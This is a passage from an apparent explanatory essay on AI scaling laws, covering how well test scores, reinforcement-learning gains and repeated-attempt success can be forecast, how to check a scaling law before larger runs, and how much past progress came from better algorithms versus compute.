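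Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how much error comes from predicting test scores from loss. For each of 66 tasks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating average loss to accuracy, then used it to predict new models' accuracy from their true loss, which excluded any error from forecasting the loss itself. The predictions were still off by 3.6 percentage points on average. The error was about four times as large on models from new families as on repeats of training runs like those used to fit the curves.

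A small neural network did better, with an average error of 2.0 points. It used the probabilities of individual words instead of the average loss, and also the accuracies from the first fifth of the run it was predicting. The S-shaped curve didn't use those early accuracies, which gave the network an advantage. But Hu and colleagues also trained a version that used the early accuracies with the average loss, and another that used the early accuracies alone. On eight of ten standard tests, the version without the loss predicted better than the one with the average loss.

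### Why two studies of test scores disagree

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tests that earlier researchers had run on language models. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

The choice of text for measuring the loss could reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one web collection seemed to reach good scores at a higher loss than models trained on another. The order switched when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of web text.

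Whether test scores followed a trend also depended on how the experiment was set up. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, the second project's scores showed no trend, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A clean curve from one laboratory may therefore not hold in another, even when both have trained models on some of the same text, as these projects had.

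Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They left out the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from training compute C, with the law

−log Q = A/C^α

where A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the score so that guessing counts as zero. The ten-step column of the invented table follows this same formula, with α at about 0.3. It can therefore describe a score that starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. The researchers chose it because it fitted their data, without deriving it from steps or errors.

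They fitted the law to runs of 3×10^18 to 6×10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 points. The smallest was 0.5, on a set of science questions, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. In the invented example, 6.7 times the compute would raise a ten-step score from 37% to 57%, so a two-point error would be small by comparison.

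Broken neural scaling laws, which allow a change of slope, had an average error of 2.5 points on the same runs. Each formula was the more accurate on six of the 12 tests.

The results differ partly because the studies had different tasks. Krajewski and colleagues trained their models with one recipe and, for this forecast, with 20 tokens per parameter, so compute was almost the only thing that changed. They found that predicting the loss first and then converting it to a score made forecasts worse, because the errors from the two steps add up. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on different text collections, and used the loss to put them on a common scale.

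The studies also define success differently. Lourie and colleagues count an S-shaped rise as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Krajewski and colleagues used a formula that can fit an S-shaped rise, but they excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing. Their method can therefore predict how a score will rise once it has started to, but it is much less useful for predicting when models will begin to solve a test that every small model fails.

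This evidence supports forecasts over small increases in compute, on popular tests and with a fixed training recipe. It doesn't show that similar forecasts would work over a hundredfold increase in compute, or on a test chosen because current models fail it.

### An S-shaped curve for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like those that pass more likely. The answers it learns from change as the model improves, so a law for the loss on a fixed collection of text doesn't describe this training.

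Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used over 400,000 hours of GPU time to look for a law that does. They measured R, the share of answers that were correct, and fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises. With B at 2, about the value they found for their best recipe, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M.

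The largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted the scores measured as training continued to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours also predicted the scores well up to 45,000.

An ordinary power law with a ceiling did much worse than the S-shaped curve. Fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it implied that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%. The S-shaped curve gave a ceiling of 64.5% for both ranges, and the actual scores levelled off near 65%. The two formulas are almost the same at high compute and differ mainly early in training.

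Khatri and colleagues also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, and larger batches had a similar effect. The benefit of these changes depends on scale, so a developer who compared the options in short runs would have chosen the worse ones.

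The forecasts apply only to recipes that stay stable, because a smooth S-shaped curve does not allow for a collapse. The original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers had become so long that the program cut them off.

The measure was also favourable because the 1,000 test problems, which the researchers had held out from the training collection, closely resembled the training problems. In some runs with small batches, scores on these problems kept rising after scores on other tests had stopped improving. An accurate forecast of scores on the held-out problems could therefore have misled someone interested in the other tests.

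Changing the measure of performance can make extrapolation better or worse. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that Elo ratings extrapolated well in Starpilot and Craftax, but average game scores didn't. Games often give rewards in uneven amounts, so a small improvement in skill can bring a large reward or none. Earlier researchers had avoided this problem by rating each program by the least compute needed to match its performance. According to the paper, that rating can be used to find the best way to divide compute, but not to predict how well a program will play.

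### The same fit with two different futures

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the S-shaped curve against a simpler law, in which the score rises by a fixed number of points with every tenfold increase in compute. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, once on mathematics problems and once on a mixture of mathematics and coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps of each run, then continued the run to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

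The two laws were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200, within the fitted range. But their forecasts for AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition, were far apart.

| Training problems | Score at step 200 | Ceiling of the S-shaped curve | Predicted gain per doubling, straight line | Variation explained by the two fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.1% | 36.1% | 3.9 points | 98.1% and 98.2% |
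| Mathematics and coding | 46.2% | 46.6% | 6.6 points | 98.7% and 98.1% |

In the run on mathematics alone, later scores stayed closer to the straight line. In the mixed run, which added about 5,000 coding problems to 48,000 mathematics problems, progress on AIME and several other tests slowed, and the S-shaped curve predicted it better.

Both laws predicted mathematics scores reasonably well but did worse on coding and planning. For LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the S-shaped fit to the mathematics run put the ceiling at 100% and the halfway point at over a million GPU-hours. These values mean the data hadn't reached the part of the curve that shows where the ceiling is.

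Cheng and colleagues offer a theory for why both laws fit. In their model, reinforcement learning mainly makes a language model more likely to choose solution strategies that work. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both laws closely approximate the resulting rise in scores over a short enough range. The theory gives no reason to trust either law far outside the range where it was fitted.

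### Does reinforcement learning need too much compute?

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning scales poorly for language models. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. One plots AIME scores against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots them against the compute used to answer each problem. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but the spacing on each axis suggests that it covers about a hundredfold range.

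Over that range, more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At the slower rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later OpenAI chart, which adds o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord concluded that ten times the reinforcement learning raises scores only about as much as three times the thinking.

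Both charts imply a gain of about 16 points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues fitted straight lines to their own AIME 2024 scores, which rise by 13 and 22 points for the same increase. Their model was much smaller, but their results suggest that OpenAI's figures weren't unusual.

Early increases in reinforcement learning were still worthwhile because they added little to total training compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the earlier training on text, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that some developers had reached or were approaching that point in 2025, and expected further gains to come mostly from longer reasoning.

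His boldest estimate is that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. He assumed that each generation used about 100 times the training compute of the last, that 1,000 times as much thinking could replace that extra training, and that getting the same gain from reinforcement learning requires scaling it up by the square of that 1,000. The estimate is very sensitive to the figure of 1,000. Jones's Hex programs needed about 15 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, or about 225 times as much for a hundredfold cut. Using 225 instead of 1,000 lowers the estimate from a million to about 50,000.

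Critics mostly disputed Ord's wider claim that training on text had also stalled. One pointed out that GPT-4.5 scored about ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software. The same critic argued that developers had moved to reinforcement learning because it offered better returns at the time. Ord answered that tests go out of date too quickly to settle the matter, and that GPT-4.5 impressed people much less than GPT-4 had.

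In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the steepness and ceiling of the curve both depended on the training recipe, so a slope taken from o1 and o3 may not apply to later models. But Cheng and colleagues note that Meta reported steady gains against the logarithm of training steps for its 2026 model Muse Spark, so each equal gain still takes several times as much training as the last.

### More attempts and longer reasoning

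A developer can also use more compute each time a model answers a question, without training it further, by having it write a longer chain of reasoning or make many separate attempts. Ord found that lengthening the reasoning a hundredfold often raises scores from about 20% to 80% on reasoning-heavy tests, though with some models and tests the gains stop well before 80%. Caballero and colleagues report a single case, on a mathematics competition, in which their unified law accurately extrapolated a curve of errors against reasoning length.

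Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one try, its probability of solving it at least once in N independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each problem and measured the share of problems solved at least once. The table includes some of their results for Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. BoxNet is a set of reasoning puzzles.

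| Model and test | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2024, before | 16% | 51% | 76% | 90% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2024, after | 33% | 67% | 79% | 83% |
| Gemma 3, BoxNet, before | 9% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemma 3, BoxNet, after | 7% | 19% | 25% | 30% |

Gemma's curve on BoxNet is nearly flat from the start, although the model failed most of the puzzles. It could solve a few puzzles fairly reliably and had almost no chance on the rest, so more attempts added little. After 16 tries, it had solved 13% of the puzzles. If every puzzle had the same 9% chance of success, four tries would have solved about 32% of them and 16 tries 78%.

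The share of problems solved in repeated tries stops rising much when the model almost never solves the remaining problems. After N tries, the gain from further tries depends mainly on how many problems have a success rate of around 1/N per try, which the average score on one try doesn't show. The share also levels off when few unsolved problems are left.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen3 did far better on AIME than before when given one try per problem, but solved two fewer problems when given 1,024. A gap that small may not mean much on its own, but the same reversal appeared on two of the other five tests. On the remaining three, the trained model was still ahead with 1,024 tries. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reversals to training that favours common successful strategies and suppresses rarer ones that a few problems need. On BoxNet, training instead made rare successes more common.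 Someone who plans to use a thousand tries can therefore choose the wrong model by comparing results from one try.

Krajewski and colleagues found a more regular curve on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. For a given model, −log Q fell as a power of the number of tries, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. They fitted this law using models trained with less than 6×10^21 FLOP and at most 32 tries. Its average error was 2.8 points on held-out data from larger models and larger numbers of tries.

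All of these figures count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. That is reasonable for programs that a computer can test. Without a reliable way to recognise the right answer, a user gains much less from a thousand attempts than the curves show.

### Less training compute, or different software

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute, although it was the better model. Extending a curve of test scores against total training compute would have predicted a worse model. Total compute had become a poor guide because OpenAI was putting more effort into reinforcement learning, where a given amount of compute could improve the model more than further training on text. The comparison doesn't show that training on text had stopped helping, because the design changed along with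 the compute.

A model's test score can change a great deal without further training. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. A model takes the test through a harness, software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its context (the information it can see at once). On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

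The 37-point gap is far larger than the average error of any test-score forecast above. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, because the standard harness is the same for every developer. The higher score better shows what Astra can do with software built to suit it. Anyone who fitted a curve using the standard harness for earlier models and OpenAI's features for Astra would wrongly attribute the difference to training compute.

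## How can one test whether a scaling law will hold at larger budgets?

A scaling law can fit its data almost perfectly and still be a poor guide, as Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's method showed. Developers therefore need tests that a wrong law would fail. Li and colleagues found a meaningful check in fewer than half of the 51 papers they surveyed, and some of those checks only measured how closely the law matched the runs used to fit it.

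### Predict larger runs before training them

The most direct test is to fit a law to small runs, use it to predict the loss of a larger run, and train that run. A large prediction error can come from outdated settings, a wrong formula or a shortage of data, and the test doesn't show which. It also can't detect a problem that appears only at budgets above that of the largest run.

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, it predicted the final loss on a large collection of its own code, and the prediction was very accurate. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the smallest run at about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's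 compute, so the fitted runs spanned a factor of about a million, and the forecast extended that range by a factor of 10,000. But OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, compute or training method, so outsiders can't tell how much the forecast's accuracy depended on the method.

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) fitted a scaling law to five runs with 11 to 411 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of two larger models, each to within 0.7%. One had 6.9 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and 640 tokens per parameter, twice the highest ratio in the fit. Together, the five small runs used about 1/300 as much compute as the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

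That figure leaves out the 435 models that Gadre and colleagues trained to choose their designs. They had also checked that the chosen designs predicted larger models well at 20 tokens per parameter, so the final test wasn't completely blind. When they looked for cases where the law would fail, they found that it became unreliable at five tokens per parameter. It also often gave poor predictions of how models trained on filtered English web text would perform on code. Its predictions for German text were good, which surprised them.

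*Predict before you train*, the particle-physics study, tested its law over a similar distance. Its models classify jets, sprays of particles from collisions. For each model size and compute budget, the researchers tried three learning rates and up to three random seeds, and kept the best run. This tuning should have kept the fitted points close to the re-tuned curve. They then trained five larger models.

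| Parameters | Compute, relative to the largest fitted budget | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 4.7 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 10 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 37 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 113 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The error didn't grow with distance from the fitted range. The law also held even though the researchers changed the training recipe. The five large runs used batches 32 times as big as those in the fitted runs and went through the data about 2.8 times, while no fitted run repeated any data.

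The five measured losses differ by only 3.5%, so an error below 1% is less impressive than it sounds. The predicted loss falls by about 3% while compute grows 24-fold, so an error of 0.66% is equivalent to changing compute by about a factor of two. The test also extrapolated less far in data than in compute, since all five models trained on about three billion jets, only three times the maximum for the fitted runs.

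More importantly, the test didn't check the law's prediction of the best model size. *Predict before you train* calculates that the best model for the full data set has 100,000 parameters or fewer, which is smaller than any model in the fit. The five test models were at least 160 times larger. A law can predict the loss accurately and still be badly wrong about the best model size, as Kaplan's was. To test the predicted size, the researchers would have to train models of several sizes at one of the larger budgets and see which did best.

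### Remove the largest runs and refit

A developer can test a scaling law without new training by fitting it to existing runs except those at the largest budget, then predicting the results of the excluded runs. Repeating this with the two largest budgets excluded, then the three largest, shows how the error grows as the law is extrapolated further.

Suppose losses follow the earlier invented law with a floor of 1.8, and a forecaster wrongly fits a pure power law to the losses at two neighbouring budgets. The table gives the error in the predicted loss at larger budgets.

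| Budgets in the fit (FLOP) | Error at 10 times the largest fitted budget | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 and 10^21 | −1.8% | −5.2% | −9.7% |
| 10^21 and 10^22 | −1.6% | −4.6% | |
| 10^22 and 10^23 | −1.4% | | |

Every forecast is too optimistic, and the error grows faster than the number of tenfold increases in compute. Random noise would produce errors in both directions. This pattern means that the curve bends in a way the formula doesn't capture, even though a 1.8% error might look acceptable on its own.

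The length of the extrapolation made a large difference when Gadre and colleagues predicted test scores. They predicted the 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate over 17 tests to within 0.05% when the fit included a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had used about 1/24 of the target's compute. Without that model, the largest run in the fit had used about 1/280 of the target's compute, and the prediction was off by 10.64%. The 0.05% was partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.94% on models trained on another text collection. Still, the jump in error shows that the test-score forecast depended on a single run, which the loss forecast didn't need.

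Removing runs by size isn't enough if the remaining runs share another limitation. Li and colleagues refitted laws to several sets of language-model runs. When they kept only models with up to about 100 million parameters, the recommended number of tokens per parameter changed greatly. The recommendation also depended largely on which token-to-parameter ratios they kept. With only runs at 18 or fewer tokens per parameter, the recommended ratio was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, and with only runs at 22 or more, it was above 22.

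This test can't reveal a bend beyond the largest run, and each refit uses fewer runs. The particle-physics researchers list their single cutoff between fitted and held-out runs as a limitation. Their fitted runs covered ten budgets, so they could repeat the test with lower cutoffs without training more models.

### Re-tune at three or more budgets

A developer can check whether the design needs to change with budget by tuning it separately at several budgets. For a learning rate, the developer tries values about a factor of two apart at each budget and records the best one. If the best value stays the same, the developer can probably keep it. If it moves steadily, the developer can fit a formula to the best values and use it to choose the setting for larger runs. Two budgets aren't enough to show a steady trend, because a straight line passes through any two points.

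In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the best learning rate fell from 0.004 for a model with 12 million parameters to 0.001 for one with a billion. They then fitted scaling laws without tuning the learning rate, using a single rate for all model sizes in each fit, and the results varied dramatically with the rate they chose. The closest fit came from a rate of 0.001, which suited only the largest models. A developer therefore can't tell from the quality of the fit whether the settings were right.

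According to one law in their survey, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the best learning rate is proportional to C^(−0.125), where C is compute. The rate falls by about 25% with each tenfold increase in compute, a change that is easy to miss in a small experiment. Over a 10,000-fold increase it falls by more than two thirds, so a developer who kept the old rate would be using about three times the recommended one.

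But tuning every run separately can add noise. Li and colleagues got less stable scaling laws when they searched for the best learning rate at each size than when they kept the rate fixed. They suspect that the best rate usually fell between the values they tried, at a distance that varied from run to run. They recommend using a fixed rate or setting it by a formula. A formula is safer when the best rate clearly changes with size, because a fixed rate would become steadily worse.

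A developer can also try to make models less sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Gadre and colleagues did this with a form of normalisation, and then kept the learning rate fixed. Rules for transferring settings, such as µP, have a similar purpose, but they need the same check at several budgets.

Re-tuning finds problems only in the settings that the developer varies. If the best batch size and weight decay both change with budget but the developer tunes only the learning rate, the tuned learning rate may partly compensate for the other two settings at small budgets but not at large ones. A formula for how the best settings change with budget is also an extrapolation, so the developer should check its prediction against a small search at a budget left out of the fit.

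### Cross old and new designs with old and new compute

A developer can test whether a new method's advantage changes with scale by running the old and new methods at both a small and a large budget, as Christiano proposed for chess engines.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran an experiment like this with SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. They tested three old solvers and three modern ones on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes and the same memory limit for each of 200 problems.

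| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 computer | Problems solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The solvers ranked differently on the new computer than on the old one. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 solver competition, was the best of the six on the new computer but solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose on the old one. Among the older solvers, Grasp ranked first on the old computer and second on the new one, while siege went from last to first. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation for MapleSat19's poor result on the old computer, but suspected that its data structures, search rules and heavy tuning for modern hardware all contributed.

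On average, the old solvers solved 27 more problems when moved to the new computer, and replacing them with new solvers on the old computer added 41. Changing both added 138. About half of that gain, roughly 70 problems, appeared only when the new solvers ran on the new computer, so testing the hardware or the software alone would not have predicted it.

That share depends on how one counts. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers in a group solves it, the old group solves 87 problems on the old computer and 124 on the new one, and the new group solves 124 and 198. Each change alone adds 37 problems and the two together add 111, so the part that needs both changes is 37 out of 111, or a third. The number of problems solved also depends on how many problems of each difficulty are in the collection, so equal gains in that number may not be equal gains in ability.

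Fichte and colleagues also tested a set of solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which give a clearer example of an improvement that depends on scale. On the old computer, his simplest solver solved 6 problems, but only 4 when a separate program simplified the problems first. On the new computer, it solved 4 without that step and 45 with it. Someone who had tested the step only on the old computer would have rejected it. A faster computer shouldn't make a solver worse, so the drop from 6 to 4 without the step shows that differences of one or two problems mean little.

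Nobody re-tuned these solvers for the other computer, so the experiment compares fixed-design curves. A developer who wants to compare re-tuned curves has to tune both designs at both budgets. Otherwise, a new method may appear to improve with scale only because the developer tuned it on large runs. Testing at two budgets can show that an advantage grows between them, but not whether it will keep growing at larger budgets.

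### Fit rival formulas and resample the data

A single fitted curve doesn't show how much the forecast depends on the choice of formula or on which runs were used. To estimate this, a developer can fit several formulas, such as a pure power law, a power law with a floor, and a more flexible law like Skaling. They can then repeat each fit on many random selections of the runs and report the spread of all the forecasts for the target budget.

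Resampling alone can make a forecast look too certain. The particle-physics researchers refitted their law 100 times, each time to a random 80% of the points. In the middle 80% of these refits, the exponent for data was between 0.057 and 0.063. But that range holds only if the irreducible loss is near zero, and values up to about 0.2 fitted the runs almost as well. With those values, the exponent could be as high as 0.09. Halving the part of the loss that depends on data takes about 120,000 times as much data if the exponent is 0.059, and about 2,200 times as much if it is 0.09.

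Agreement between studies can also be misleading. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* compares published laws for language models and finds that nearly all studies that fitted a pure power law got an exponent near 0.05. This agreement shows that their measurements were similar, but it doesn't show that a pure power law is the right formula, since the paper gives an exponent of about 0.154 for the loss above an irreducible level.

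The fitting program needs checking too. Li and colleagues refitted the data that Epoch AI had recovered from the Chinchilla paper. When they started the program at the paper's published constants, it ended at almost the same constants, although a wider search found a closer fit. Someone who tried only that starting point could easily have mistaken the result for independent confirmation. Changing the fitting program, or how it penalised errors, also changed the recommended model sizes.

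A forecaster can use the spread of predicted scaling laws to decide which run to train next. In *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2025) trained a statistical model on the training curves of some small language models and used it to predict the missing curves of others. Repeating this many times gave them a range of scaling laws. They then added the training curves expected to reduce the uncertainty most, which brought the forecast close to the law fitted to all the curves. But they fitted a pure power law every time, so the range doesn't include the possibility that loss levels off at a floor.

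A narrow spread doesn't rule out errors that all the fits share. If every small run used a warmup that was too long, as in Kaplan's experiments, changing the formula or the random selection of runs wouldn't remove the error.

### State beforehand what result would refute the law

Developers can make a forecast harder to reinterpret by writing it down before the large run starts. Otherwise, they can usually find a reason to call it a success afterwards, whether by dropping a small run that fits poorly, changing the formula or deciding that a 3% error is close enough. The record should include the runs in the fit, the formula, the planned settings, the predicted result and the error that would count as failure.

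Before the model had finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how well smaller models had done on them. It then predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in each group. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

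OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 didn't cover the hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely for anyone to measure a trend. On a test called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have given a badly wrong forecast. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more abilities before future large runs began, and hoped others would do the same.

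The threshold for deciding that a scaling law has failed is best set in terms of compute, because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. If the law is L = E + a·C^(−b) and the measured loss exceeds E by r times the predicted amount, the run has done only as well as the law predicts for r^(−1/b) times its compute. For example, if b is 0.15 and the excess is 10% higher than predicted, the run has done as well as the law predicts for about 53% of its compute.

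A public record also lets other people repeat the tests, but papers often report too little for that. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 40 describe the model training, but only 29 describe the evaluation and 28 the curve fitting. Only 19 share analysis code, and 17 provide the measured scores or the models. Other researchers can't easily refit the curves in the remaining 34 papers with a different formula or with the largest runs left out.

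Registering a forecast doesn't make the test any harder. A developer who allows a 10% error in the loss will probably pass even with a poor scaling law.

### A plan for a lab that can afford 1% of its target run

Suppose a lab wants to train a language model with 10^24 FLOP using a new recipe, and has 10^22 FLOP for tests. It could divide its test budget as follows.

| Purpose | Runs | Share of test budget |
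|---|---|---|
| Tune the new recipe and the model size | 64 at 10^17 FLOP, 64 at 10^18, 32 at 10^19, 16 at 10^20 | 20% |
| Tune the old recipe for comparison | 16 at 10^18, 8 at 10^20 | 8% |
| Repeat the best run to measure noise | 4 at 10^20 | 4% |
| Predict larger runs | 1 at 10^21, 1 at 5×10^21 | 60% |
| Reserve for failed runs | | 8% |

The lab first checks whether the best settings change between 10^17 and 10^20 FLOP, and fits a formula to any change. It can try fewer combinations at the larger budgets because results from the smaller budgets narrow the range to search. It then compares the two recipes at 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP to see whether the new one's advantage is growing or shrinking.

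Next, the lab fits several formulas to the tuned runs and writes down its forecasts for the two larger runs. Suppose its preferred law has an irreducible loss of 1.75 and an exponent of 0.15, and predicts a loss of 2.20 at 5×10^21 FLOP. The lab could decide in advance to reject the law if the measured loss is above 2.25, which is what the law predicts for half the compute.

The run at 5×10^21 FLOP uses 50 times as much compute as the largest tuned run, but the target needs 200 times the compute of that 5×10^21 run. The lab can test a longer extrapolation by refitting the law without any run above 10^19 FLOP and predicting the result at 5×10^21, which is 500 times as much compute. If that prediction fails while the 50-fold one succeeds, the lab has little reason to trust the final 200-fold extrapolation.

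Even if the law passes every test, the results cover only budgets up to 5×10^21 FLOP and the design changes the lab tried. The lab might run out of fresh text at 10^23 FLOP, or the curve might bend there for a reason that no smaller run could reveal. If the lab switches to a different optimizer or data mixture for the final run, it will be relying on a law tested only with the old ones.

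## What do these limits imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Most forecasts of AI progress extend a historical curve, whose slope mixes the effects of more compute and better designs.

Suppose that a score P depends on training compute C and on time t in years, because designs improve:

P = a·log₁₀C + b·t

Here a is the gain in score from ten times the compute, and b is the yearly gain from better designs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the growth of compute in notable models at 4.1-fold a year, so log₁₀C rises by 0.61 a year and the score rises by 0.61a + b points a year. We can estimate this total from the data, but not a and b separately, because every pair of values that gives the same total fits equally well.

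The table explains an invented index that rises by 11 points a year in three ways.

| Explanation of the past | Gain from ten times the compute | Yearly gain from better designs | Forecast per year if compute keeps growing 4.1-fold | If it grows about 2-fold | If it stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute did everything | 18 | 0 | 11 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Both contributed | 10 | 4.8 | 11 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
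| Better designs did everything | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

All three explanations fit the past perfectly, and their forecasts differ only once the growth rate of compute changes.

The middle row assumes that efficiency improves 3-fold a year, meaning each year's designs need a third as much compute as the previous year's to reach the same score. Combined with the growth in compute, this has the same effect as a 12.3-fold increase in compute alone, or 1.09 tenfold increases. A forecaster who attributes the whole gain to compute, which grew by only 0.61 tenfold increases, overstates the gain from each tenfold increase by a factor of about 1.8.

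That sum assumes that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, both growth rates describe the same models, and a better design saves the same factor at every budget. The last assumption is doubtful, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM seems to grow with compute. In the extreme case, the whole 3-fold gain could come from taking one design that scales well and running it at ever larger budgets. Ten times the compute would then add 18 points for that design, so the 18-point figure would not be an overstatement.

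### How much of past progress came from better designs?

The 3-fold figure goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who also made the 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. Their 90% interval was 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to about 1.5-fold per year.

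Because models from the same year differ in size and training data, a statistical analysis can separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. But Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers don't choose their budgets at random. They can test their methods in small runs and then decide how much to spend. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the analysis attributes to data some of the gains that came from the methods, and its estimate of efficiency progress is too low. If labs with good methods use less data because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high.

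Whitfill suspects that the estimated yearly rate of progress is too high. That rate is the effect of time divided by the exponent for data. Ho and colleagues' analysis gave an exponent of about 0.04, while experiments that held the method fixed gave about 0.37. If the larger exponent is right, the estimate is about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap between the exponents to the size of the models in their data.

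If the growth rate were literally nine times slower, the yearly gain would fall from 3-fold to about 13%. Crediting all progress to compute would then overstate the return on compute by a factor of only about 1.1.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 3-fold estimate, calls Whitfill's point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." The essay still guesses that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This is partly because several estimation methods suggest fast progress, and partly because gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, scores far higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU exam with the same training compute. At 10-fold a year, the overstatement would be about 2.6-fold.

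Some of the estimates behind such guesses are very noisy. Comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4, for example, would imply a 240-million-fold gain per year. Epoch AI also suspects that much of the measured gain came from better data. For instance, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, usually without counting the larger model's compute.

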